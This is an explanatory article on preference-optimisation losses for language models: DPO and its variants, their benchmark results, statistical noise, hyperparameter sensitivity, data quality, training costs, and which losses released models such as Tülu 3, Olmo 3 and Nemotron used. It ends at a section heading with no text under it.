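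The results for ORPO conflict less than they seem to. The ORPO paper's best-known result was a raw win rate of 11.3% to 12.2%, against 11.0% for a DPO model. Meng and colleagues measured 12.2% for ORPO and 12.5% for DPO on Mistral-Base. ORPO and DPO tie in both comparisons. ORPO's large wins were over DPO runs that used an unusually high learning rate.

Meng and colleagues' setup favours SimPO in less obvious ways. Their search ranges allow four times as many hyperparameter combinations for SimPO as for DPO. They also tried no β below 0.01 for DPO, although DPO did better at 0.01 than at 0.1 on Mistral-Base. Gorbatovski and colleagues later searched lower values on the same kind of chat data and found that DPO did best at 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.005 for Mistral-7B.

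Meng and colleagues handicapped ORPO in a different way, by keeping the SFT term in its loss even though they started from a model that had already been through SFT. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this combination on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the SFT term raised ORPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.4% to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. But without that term, ORPO's loss is close to SimPO's with no target margin. The 24.1% result therefore supports ORPO's way of scoring responses, not the one-stage method its inventors proposed.

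### Tests on equal terms

Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed no new method. They used the same SFT stage for all eight losses they compared, added a β to ORPO, and tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates. For mathematics, they trained on step-by-step solutions and scored only the final answers, so no AI judge could bias the result.

The first two columns of scores in the table are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama models. The last column is the average percentage of correct answers on six sets of math problems for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters.

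| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO without SFT term | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| Four pointwise losses | 10.3–10.6 | 20.8–23.2 | 13.5–17.3 | 30.8–31.0 |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO score within 1.4 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2 after length control, and each score has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8. ORPO leads DPO by 4.9 points in the raw win rate but by 1.4 after length control, so longer answers probably account for most of its lead. In mathematics, DPO has the highest average at 7 billion parameters and ties with ORPO at 14 billion. On an easier task, summarising Reddit posts, models trained with each of the eight losses won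 between 87% and 93% of comparisons.

This time SimPO had the smaller search, with 7 runs against DPO's 18 for the 8-billion-parameter chat model. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried only one learning rate and one ratio of γ to β for SimPO. A wider search might have raised its score, but probably not by the 4 to 6 points that Meng and colleagues reported.

The pointwise losses, which treat the two responses separately, did clearly worse on the larger models. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to some prompts having high scores for every response. Suppose the two responses to one prompt score 1.0 and 0.8, and the two responses to another score 0.2 and 0. A pairwise loss uses only the difference, which is 0.2 for both prompts, so whatever raised both scores for the first prompt cancels out. A pointwise loss pushes the response scoring 0.8 down and the one scoring 0.2 up, even though the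 first scored far higher, so the model has to use capacity to tell the prompts apart. In a simulation with very small networks, they found that how much this hurt the pointwise losses depended on the network's capacity.

Their finding that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses matters more than the choice of score holds for the log-ratio and the log-odds, but their appendix contains an exception. With a score from f-DPO, a variant that replaces the usual KL divergence, the pairwise loss reached only 28.4 on mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter model. That is 4.4 points below DPO, a larger gap than the one between pairwise and pointwise losses on the same test. A bad score can apparently hurt performance substantially, even if the popular ones perform alike. The eight losses don't include KTO, so its place in this ranking is unknown.

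### Other comparisons

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their own length-normalised version of DPO, on prompts unlike the training data. At their best settings, the three scored within 0.05 points of each other on average. In one head-to-head comparison, SimPO's answers beat DPO's 51.1% of the time and lost 47.5%.

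The methods differed more away from their best settings. SimPO and LN-DPO scored higher on average than DPO across the whole grid of settings that Ahrabian and colleagues tried. For someone who can do only a few training runs, this average may be a better guide than the best score. But it depends on which settings are in the grid, and including more bad values for DPO would lower DPO's average. Ahrabian's group tried to limit this by widening each range until the results levelled off or became very erratic.

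DPO beat SimPO in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a study of training on weak models' responses. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same pairs, once with each loss. DPO averaged 63.4 over 11 benchmarks and SimPO 62.4, with a wider gap on AlpacaEval 2, 36.1 to 28.4. They tried up to 32 combinations of settings for SimPO, but no learning rate above 3 × 10⁻⁷. Meng and colleagues' best rates for SimPO ranged from that value to 10⁻⁶, so the search may have stopped too low.

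Model size can reverse the ranking of methods. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), SimPO ranked last among the offline methods at 3 billion parameters and first at 7 billion.

| Model size | SFT | DPO | KTO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 18.4% | 14.4% | 15.3% | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 83.9% | 80.2% | 85.8% |

The smaller model's results deserve less weight. Its accuracy was low after every kind of training, and SFT alone beat all the preference methods. DPO also gained almost 70 points between 3 and 7 billion parameters, which suggests that the smaller model was failing for a reason unrelated to preferences, such as the format of its answers. In another set of runs in the same study, DPO, IPO and KTO finished within 3.2 points of each other, and SimPO finished more than 10 points behind DPO.

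Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested DPO and several variants on 13 benchmarks, starting from a model with SFT, a model without it, and a model already tuned to follow instructions. Their main findings were that small subsets of the training data often gave nearly the best results, that mathematics improved more than complex reasoning, and that starting from the instruction-tuned model made answers more truthful. They do not name a best loss among them.

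### How large a gap could be chance?

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. If a model wins a share p of them, the standard error of its win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{805}}$$

which is 1.3 points at a win rate of 15% and 1.7 points at 40%. The errors that Meng and colleagues report for their trained models, 0.9 to 1.4 points, are slightly smaller because the judge's verdicts are graded instead of simple wins and losses.

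If two models with win rates near 25% answered different prompts, a lead of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. They answer the same prompts, though, and tend to win and lose on the same ones, which cancels part of the error. Meng and colleagues' plots contain the numbers for a direct estimate. On Mistral-Base, SimPO won and DPO lost on 9.6% of prompts, and the reverse happened on 2.6%. SimPO's lead in outright wins is then 7.0 points, with a standard error of

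$$\sqrt{\frac{0.096 + 0.026 - 0.070^2}{805}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 points. On Mistral-Instruct, where the two models disagreed on more prompts, the same calculation gives 1.7 points.

A lead on AlpacaEval 2 therefore has to be about 2.4 to 3.4 points before chance in the choice of prompts becomes an unlikely explanation. SimPO's leads over DPO in Meng and colleagues' table are large enough, at 3.8 to 6.4 points, but the 1.4-point spread among Gorbatovski and colleagues' four pairwise methods is too small. Detecting a true difference of one point 80% of the time would take roughly 9,000 to 18,000 prompts.

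Training also adds randomness, because a different random seed gives a different model. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, DPO's accuracy at 3 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across seeds. SimPO's lead over DPO at 7 billion was also 2.0 points. If both methods varied that much at 7 billion, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

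Searching more settings also raises a method's best score by chance. If every setting were equally good and the errors were independent, the best of 48 runs would exceed the true value by 2.2 standard deviations on average, and the best of 12 by 1.6. With an error of 1.5 points per run, SimPO's larger search would add 0.9 points to its lead over DPO. That is too little to explain SimPO's whole lead in Meng and colleagues' table, but as large as many improvements that papers on new variants report.

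### Settings can matter more than the loss

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much DPO's results change when only the learning rate and β change. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and scored them on 11 benchmarks. At 4 billion parameters, the best settings beat the worst by 295 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below SFT.

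SimPO's leads over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in Meng and colleagues' table convert to between 31 and 75 Elo points, though the conversion is rough because the models, opponents and judges differ. No careful researcher would publish DPO's worst settings, but if incomplete tuning lowered the DPO baseline by just a quarter of the 295-point range, that would be enough to create a lead as large as SimPO's biggest.

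Settings copied from an earlier paper can do badly on a new dataset. Mahadik and colleagues trained the same models on two preference datasets, Dolci and UltraFeedback, with the same nine combinations of learning rate and β. For the smallest model, the same combination was best on both datasets, but at 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best combination on Dolci was the worst on UltraFeedback. Each combination had only one training run, so some of these rankings could change with another seed.

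The best settings Gorbatovski and colleagues found vary just as widely between tasks. DPO's best β was 0.003 for chat with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 0.05 for Reddit summaries and 0.1 for mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. SimPO's best β ranged from 0.5 to 20. A group that compares a new chat method with DPO at the usual β of 0.1 may be setting DPO's β more than thirty times too high.

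The best settings for DPO depend on the test, even for one model and one dataset. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments with the 4-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ worked best on chat benchmarks, while one five times as high worked best on tests with fixed answers. The loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide to performance on either kind of test, and for the smallest model the settings with the lowest loss were the worst for chat. The choice of AI judge mattered less. Two judges ranked the nine combinations of settings almost identically for every model except the smallest, but they could still share a bias, such as one towards long answers.

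### Better data and new responses

Better labels have helped more than changing the loss. Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment using a stronger reward model to rank the responses. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, IPO's from 35.6% to 46.8% and SimPO's from 44.7% to 53.7%, though KTO gained only one point. DPO with the new labels beat SimPO with the old ones by 3.5 points. With the new labels, DPO and SimPO tied at 47.5% on raw win rate, and IPO had the highest Arena-Hard score by 0.1 points. They conclude that the differences between methods shrink as the starting model and the data improve.

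The choice of dataset also matters. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) trained two models with DPO on each of five public preference datasets and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
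| "ORPO" (a dataset, not the method) | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |

Replacing UltraFeedback with TuluDPO added 2.6 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen. For comparison, DPO and SimPO differed by 1.0 point on a similar average in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Djuhera and colleagues also found that in four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback, a separate reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They selected good pairs from all five datasets to build a new one, UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave better results on key benchmarks.

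They kept the training settings the same for every dataset to make the comparison fair. Mahadik and colleagues' results suggest that this can still be unfair, because one set of values may suit TuluDPO and not UltraFeedback. Part of the gap between datasets may therefore come from the settings. The experiment with new labels is stronger evidence for the value of data, because the new labels improved DPO, IPO and SimPO by much more than SimPO's lead over DPO.

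There is much less evidence about sampling new responses during training, because most of these comparisons are offline by design. The Instruct setups come closest, since the model writes its own responses once before training. They scored much higher than the Base setups, but they also started from better models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* includes SGRPO, a relative of the online method GRPO. In one test SGRPO scored 32.5% and DPO scored 34.0%, but SFT alone also scored 34.0%, so that test can't show what sampling adds. The *Humanline* experiments use online training as the standard for improved offline losses to match, which suggests that ordinary offline losses fall short of it.

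### The case for the variants

Meng and colleagues can reasonably answer the charge that their baselines were weak. They tuned the learning rate separately for every method and warned that earlier papers may have neglected this. For Llama-3-Base, they chose the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, by testing DPO, and then used it for all methods. They also took advice from one of KTO's inventors, and one of CPO's inventors checked their CPO runs.

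SimPO also beat DPO on a fifth model, Gemma-2-9B, scoring 72.4% to DPO's 67.8% on AlpacaEval 2, although the two were nearly equal on Arena-Hard, at 59.1% and 58.9%. Human voters on Chatbot Arena also liked the SimPO version, which ranked 25th, up from 36th for the original model. Meng and colleagues report no ranking for the DPO version, so the rise can't show which loss people prefer. The evidence supports a real advantage for SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 under their recipe, but it mostly disappears when other groups change the recipe or the test.

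Variants can also have advantages that benchmark scores don't measure. SimPO and ORPO need no reference model, which saves some time and a little memory. ORPO also skips the separate SFT stage, but this is a weaker reason to choose it. Trained directly from the base model, it scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 in Gorbatovski and colleagues' test, 9.3 points below their two-stage version. The extra stage can also be short, because SFT on a tenth of their chat data gave nearly the same final quality as SFT on all of it.

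Of the variants, KTO has the clearest use of its own, because it can also train on single labelled responses, which DPO can't use until someone turns them into pairs. Meng and colleagues' comparison used pairs, which suits DPO.

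## Which variants are used to train released models?

Developers who publish their training recipes have mostly chosen DPO, sometimes with its log-ratios averaged over tokens. No developer described below reports using IPO, KTO, ORPO or SimPO for a final model. When several losses score about the same, developers can choose by cost, convenience or the data they have.

Use in a released model is stronger evidence of a variant's success than library support or citations. Hugging Face's TRL library offers fifteen loss types, but adding one takes little code and doesn't show that anyone uses it. Citation counts rise even when a developer tries a method and rejects it, as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, did with SimPO. Inventors also release models to demonstrate their own methods, including Contextual AI's 56 models and the SimPO versions of Llama-3. These models show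 that a method works, but not that anyone else chose it.

### The first models trained with DPO

Hugging Face's Zephyr-β and Ai2's Tülu 2 used DPO in autumn 2023, and Zephyr-β helped make the method practical. Lambert counts Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, both from 2024, among the models that followed with DPO or a variant. He doesn't distinguish DPO from its variants, so his list shows that the approach had spread to large companies and very large models, but not the exact loss each company used.

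### Tülu 3's choice of loss

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public account of a developer choosing between variants. It describes Ai2's versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The team trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback with four methods and averaged each resulting model's scores over their benchmarks.

| Method | Runs | Average score |
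|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO beat the SFT model, so they tuned it further and used it for the released models. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{r_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{r_l}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

Here r_w and r_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and |y_w| and |y_l| are their lengths in tokens. This variant averages log-probabilities over tokens, as SimPO does, but keeps the reference model and has no target margin. The final models used β = 5. For two responses of 200 tokens each, that is the same as ordinary DPO with β = 0.025.

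The test is weak evidence that normalisation improves DPO. The single DPO run made three passes over the data, while the best normalised run made one. With three passes and the same learning rate as DPO, the normalised loss scored between 46.8 and 55.7 depending on β, so it beat DPO by half a point at best. At β = 5, cutting three passes to one raised the normalised loss's score from 53.4 to 57.3, and DPO might have gained from the same change. SimPO had only two runs, far fewer than its inventors used in their search.

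The choice of data may also have helped. Meng and colleagues found that the same change clearly improved DPO only on Mistral-Base, whose preference pairs had a strong length bias and also came from UltraFeedback.

SimPO's lower memory use gave it little advantage at Ai2 either, because Lambert and colleagues computed the reference model's log-probabilities in advance. Compute did count against PPO, which took 28 hours on two machines and scored slightly below a DPO run that took 4 hours on one.

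Tülu 3 therefore kept length normalisation without using SimPO, the method that had made it well known. The captions in *Tülu 3* attribute the normalised loss to Meng and colleagues, but a footnote attributes it to the original DPO paper and credits Meng's group with finding settings that worked. The published DPO loss does not divide by length, which supports the captions' attribution.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

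Tülu 3 had a third stage, which Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy generates an answer, and a program checks it. The policy receives a reward of 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, with a KL penalty as in RLHF. Other groups had already trained models this way on mathematics alone. Ai2 used about 30,000 prompts, half mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints a program can check, such as a required format.

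The results for the largest model show how differently the last two stages affected it.

| Tülu 3, 405 billion parameters | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Average, including safety | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO produced nearly all of the improvement in chat but lowered the model's MATH score, which RLVR then raised above its pre-DPO level. RLVR added only 0.4 points to the average at 8 billion parameters and 0.1 at 70 billion, so in late 2024 it was still a small addition to a recipe that relied on DPO.

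From 2025 the balance shifted toward RLVR as developers began to build models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Mathematics and code supplied many problems with checkable answers. RLVR suits these problems because the policy learns from its own new responses, and because an answer-checking program is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The RLVR stage grew quickly. Ai2 used about 105,000 prompts for the reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), including some chat prompts whose responses an AI judge scored. The training sets that NVIDIA lists in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) total about 350,000 tasks, including those NVIDIA later removed because its SFT model always solved them.

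Many of these runs use GRPO, which needs no value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In Olmo 3's version, if 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Like a preference pair, this compares responses to the same prompt, but the policy generates the responses during training and the labels come from checking them. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, so Ai2 discards it. Ai2 had already used GRPO for the 1- and 32-billion-parameter models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

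Reinforcement learning also replaced DPO for some of the training on answers with no checkable result. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA trained a large model to compare responses and explain its judgement, then used its scores as rewards. NVIDIA arranged the 16 responses to each prompt in a ring and compared each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The whole sequence after SFT was RLVR, this form of RLHF, and RLVR again. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a similar sequence, with a separate stage for software engineering. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which covers the largest model, describes SFT and RLVR followed by distillation, in which several specialised teacher models correct the student's own responses.

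Ai2 dropped the KL penalty from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, as other developers had begun to do, and saw no over-optimisation. SimPO and ORPO similarly omit the reference model, although Ai2 kept it in Olmo 3's preference loss. Whether the penalty is safe to drop probably depends on the setup. In the Tülu 3 experiments, lowering the penalty usually let the policy drift further and reduced its average score, even with checkable rewards.

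### Preference losses in 2025 and 2026

Offline preference losses remained useful, mostly as a low-compute stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 experiments give one reason to run DPO before reinforcement learning. RLVR reached the same training rewards whether it started from an SFT model or a DPO model, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point. Stronger starting models also usually did better on test problems.

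Ai2 trained Olmo 3 with length-normalised DPO. It had found that more SFT on reasoning text from Qwen3-32B, a strong open model, made its own SFT model worse. The same text helped when Ai2 paired it with weaker responses from Qwen3-0.6B and used the pairs for DPO. The idea came from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which holds that the gap in quality between two responses matters more than the quality of either. A preference loss can therefore improve a model using a teacher's text even when further SFT on that text doesn't help. According to *Olmo 3*, most other recent reasoning models had skipped preference tuning, with Hugging Face's SmolLM3 as an exception.

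A Swiss project used a less common method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), for *Apertus* (2025), a family of multilingual open models. QRPO did about as well as DPO at 8 billion parameters and better at 70 billion. The developers had not yet applied RLVR. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) presents the method as a remedy for a weakness of training on preference pairs. DPO pushes down the probability of the rejected response even when both responses are better than what the policy would generate.

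QRPO learns from single responses with numerical rewards. DPO needs pairs because subtracting two rewards removes the unknown constant Z(x), but QRPO makes that constant computable. It replaces each reward with a quantile u, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. For responses from the reference model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

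for every prompt. The ideal log-ratio of a response is then u/β − log Z, and a squared loss can aim for it directly. At β = 0.1, the best response should become about 10 times as probable as under the reference model, while a median one should fall to about a fifteenth of its original probability.

A year later, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) switched to DPO. The 70-billion-parameter model went through reinforcement learning, then offline DPO, then online DPO, which collects new responses from the policy. The 8-billion-parameter model had only the online version of DPO. Ai2 used the reverse of the 70-billion-parameter model's order, with preference training before reinforcement learning.

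NVIDIA used another variant to train *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a model that handles images and sound as well as text. The first of its five stages after SFT was mixed preference optimization, which combines DPO with binary classifier optimization (BCO). DPO teaches the policy which of two responses is better, and BCO teaches it whether each is good enough on its own. BCO is related to KTO, which makes this the closest of these recipes to KTO.

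The table puts these choices together. The entries for SmolLM3 and for LFM2, a model from the company Liquid AI, rely on Lambert's account.

| Model | Date | Preference loss | Place in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | January 2025 | DPO | Before RLVR |
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | DPO or a close variant | After SFT |
| Apertus | September 2025 | QRPO | After SFT, with no RLVR |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | Length-normalised DPO | Before RLVR |
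| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | Length-normalised DPO | Before reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | None reported | – |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | None reported | – |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | April 2026 | DPO with BCO | First stage after SFT |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | None reported | – |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | October 2026 | DPO, offline then online | After reinforcement learning |

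Seven of the ten models have a preference stage, and most of those use DPO or a small modification of it. The sample is too small to give reliable percentages, and eight of the ten models come from just Ai2, NVIDIA and the Apertus project. Still, it shows that developers were willing to try new losses. Apertus used QRPO, which was only about two months old when the model was released, so familiarity alone can't explain why IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO are missing.

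Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, thinks DPO works best in recipes that draw on many teacher models, as Ai2's do. He says DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, because most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can reach higher scores.

### Closed models

Outsiders can't check that judgement against the strongest models, because closed developers rarely disclose their training objectives. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data, and that most successful models came with little information about their recipes. Djuhera and colleagues likewise found that most frontier developers do not disclose their preference pairs. A company can withhold its data and still describe its loss, but if it publishes neither, it could be using a variant heavily without outsiders knowing.

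The published recipes are also not a random sample. Many come from non-profit or academic projects, which have smaller budgets and more reason to choose a cheap offline loss. DPO is therefore probably more common in published recipes than in the training of the strongest closed models. The direction of the bias is unclear for particular variants, because a company that found a better loss would have a commercial reason not to publish it.

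## What did it cost to invent and test a variant?

By the spring of 2024, a researcher with an idea for a new preference loss could download almost everything needed to test it. One SimPO training run took an hour on a rented machine with eight H100 graphics processors and cost roughly $24. A thorough comparison with other methods could cost a thousand times as much. Other organisations had already paid far more for the model and the preference labels.

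### Models, data and software

Five months after DPO appeared, *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) combined a free base model, AI-labelled preferences, open training code and AI-judged tests in one public recipe. The table shows when each piece, and some later additions, became available.

| Input | Available from | Work it saved |
|---|---|---|
| TRL, Hugging Face's training library | 2020, with DPO from August 2023 | Writing the training code |
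| MT-Bench and AlpacaEval | Mid-2023 | Paying people to judge answers |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Pretraining a strong small model |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | Collecting preference labels |
| Zephyr's settings and the Alignment Handbook, a set of training scripts | Autumn 2023 | Finding a recipe that works |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | April 2024 | Building a better model and harder tests |

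UltraFeedback probably filled the largest gap. Cui and colleagues called data the "first and primary issue" for open projects on learning from feedback. Most earlier public preference data was small or narrow. OpenAI's summarisation set had 92,858 pairs for a single task. Anthropic's helpfulness set had 118,263 pairs, but its responses averaged only 95 tokens. UltraFeedback has four scored responses per prompt, which yield 340,025 pairs, and its responses average 305 tokens.

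Later groups reused the whole recipe. For SimPO's Base setups, Meng and colleagues followed Zephyr's pipeline, using Hugging Face's cleaned versions of the same two datasets and the Alignment Handbook's code. They also adopted the Llama 3 model and the Arena-Hard benchmark quickly, as both were only about a month old when SimPO came out in May 2024.

### The delay before autumn 2023

DPO's code was simple from the start, but most open chat models still used only SFT in the summer of 2023. Lambert says it took until about autumn for people to find the right data and settings.

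Zephyr's most important setting was a very low learning rate. Tunstall's team used a peak of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷, forty times lower, for DPO. The DPO paper had already used a low default of 10⁻⁶, but it had tested smaller models on narrower tasks, and users could easily assume that a rate suited to SFT would also suit DPO. The lesson spread slowly, and the DPO baselines in the ORPO paper, from March 2024, still used ten times Zephyr's DPO rate.

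The low rate was public in May, so the lack of data and a base model probably explains more of the delay. Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback came out within weeks of each other, and Zephyr followed before the end of October.

The data also needed work. Tunstall and colleagues first ran SFT on all 1.47 million conversations in UltraChat, which GPT-3.5 had generated. The resulting model put capital letters in the wrong places and opened answers to simple questions with remarks about having no personal experiences. They corrected the capitals and filtered the set down to about 200,000 conversations. For DPO, they took the highest-scoring UltraFeedback response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Always rejecting the worst response would have made the pairs less varied and the two responses in each pair easier to tell apart.

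Each training experiment typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback. Zephyr was still weak in mathematics and coding, and the team did not examine safety. But a small group had trained a competitive chat model without human annotators or reinforcement learning, and had released the code and data needed to repeat the work.

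### A new loss in code

Once the recipe was in place, implementing a new loss often required changing one line. The pseudocode below calculates four losses for one preference pair. It uses the hinge version of SLiC from *Generalized Preference Optimization*.

```
# c = chosen, r = rejected
# lp = log-probability under the policy, ref = under the reference model
# n = number of tokens

gap = (lp_c - ref_c) - (lp_r - ref_r)
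avg = lp_c / n_c - lp_r / n_r

DPO:    loss = -log_sigmoid(beta * gap)
SLiC:   loss = max(0, 1 - beta * gap)
IPO:    loss = (gap - 1 / (2 * tau)) ** 2
SimPO:  loss = -log_sigmoid(beta * avg - gamma)
```

The code that loads the data, computes the log-probabilities and updates the model stays the same. ORPO needs a few more lines for the log-odds and the SFT term. KTO takes the most work of the well-known variants because it needs a different data format and an extra pass through the model for its reference point.

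A short formula can still be hard to find. IPO's one-line loss came from a long derivation, and it is also easy to get wrong, as Hugging Face did in its first version. The short code mainly made testing quick, because anyone with a formula could find out the same day whether it worked at all.

### The price of a comparison

Meng and colleagues report that one pass over the data with Llama-3-8B on eight H100s took 73 minutes for DPO and 60 minutes for SimPO, or 9.7 and 8 GPU-hours. In 2024, renting an H100 cost from about $2 an hour at small providers to about $12 at the largest cloud companies. The estimates below assume $3 an hour and scale with the price.

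Meng's group also published the range of settings it searched for each of nine methods, including four learning rates for each. The nine methods have 244 combinations of settings in total, or 976 across the four model setups. The table uses DPO's running time for every method with a reference model and SimPO's for the others.

| Experiment | Runs | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
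| SimPO, one run | 1 | 8 | $24 |
| DPO, one run | 1 | 9.7 | $29 |
| DPO, all settings, one model | 12 | 117 | $350 |
| SimPO, all settings, one model | 48 | 384 | $1,150 |
| Nine methods, all settings, one model | 244 | 2,100 | $6,300 |
| Nine methods, all settings, four setups | 976 | 8,400 | $25,300 |

The last row is an upper estimate for the search, because the SimPO paper lists the ranges but not the number of runs. Choosing the learning rate first and then the other settings would take about 350 runs and $9,000. Neither estimate includes the SFT stage, early tests of batch size and training length, or generating new responses for the Instruct setups.

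Judging one model on AlpacaEval 2 adds about $10, assuming roughly 1,200 tokens for each of the 805 comparisons and GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 price of $10 per million input tokens. Judging all 976 models would cost more than $9,000. Repeating each method's best setting with five more random seeds in all four setups would add another $4,700 in training costs.

A university group with a grant or its own machines can afford these sums, but most individuals can't. The cost of compute is also a poor reason for a weak DPO baseline, because a researcher who has spent $1,150 tuning a new loss on one model can search DPO's 12 settings for another $350. The expensive part is testing many rival methods on several models with repeated runs.

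IPO needed even less compute, because Azar and colleagues tested it on toy problems that ran on a four-core virtual machine. Its users had to supply the compute to test it on language models.

### Costs that other people paid

A $24 training run starts from a model that somebody else has pretrained. Meta used about 1.3 million H100-hours to pretrain Llama 3 8B, which would cost $3.9 million at $3 an hour. That is roughly 150 times the compute in the full comparison above. Without free weights, none of the university groups could have tested a variant at this scale.

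The labels were also expensive to make but free to download. Cui's team does not state what UltraFeedback cost, but the published token counts allow a rough estimate. GPT-4 gave each response four quality scores and wrote a critique of it. If each score took a separate request, the prompts, responses and critiques alone would have cost about $17,000 at GPT-4's 2023 prices. The grading instructions and GPT-4's explanations of its scores would have added to that.

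Methods that need new labels can't spread this cost over many users. One example is Direct Nash Optimization, in which GPT-4 compares freshly generated responses between rounds of training. *Batched Prompting for Efficient GPT-4 Annotatio* (languagemodels, 2025), a HackerNoon summary of the work, reports that an experiment with 600,000 training inputs cost about $6,000 per round for generating responses and $34,000 for GPT-4's annotations. Training was relatively cheap. Offline variants became popular with small groups partly because they could all use the same labels.

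Most groups still lacked the resources to test large models. If compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters, comparing the nine methods on a model with 405 billion parameters would take about 107,000 H100-hours, or $320,000. Larger models also need more machines, which makes them harder to run efficiently. The papers that introduced IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO tested no model above 30 billion parameters, so they do not show whether their results hold for the largest models.

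### Team sizes

ORPO and SimPO each had three authors, KTO had five, DPO had six and IPO had seven. Like the costs, the author counts were higher for the projects that built the shared resources, with 12 for UltraFeedback and 14 for Zephyr.

Author counts are a crude measure of effort because they leave out how long each person worked and who else helped. Meng and colleagues thank 14 people by name for feedback, including Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, and Lewis Tunstall, the first author of *Zephyr*. Three people wrote the paper, but they had access to the specialists who knew the method and the code best. IPO required little beyond the time of seven Google DeepMind researchers who could do the theory. For most variants, researchers' pay probably cost more than compute.

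### Losses written by GPT-4

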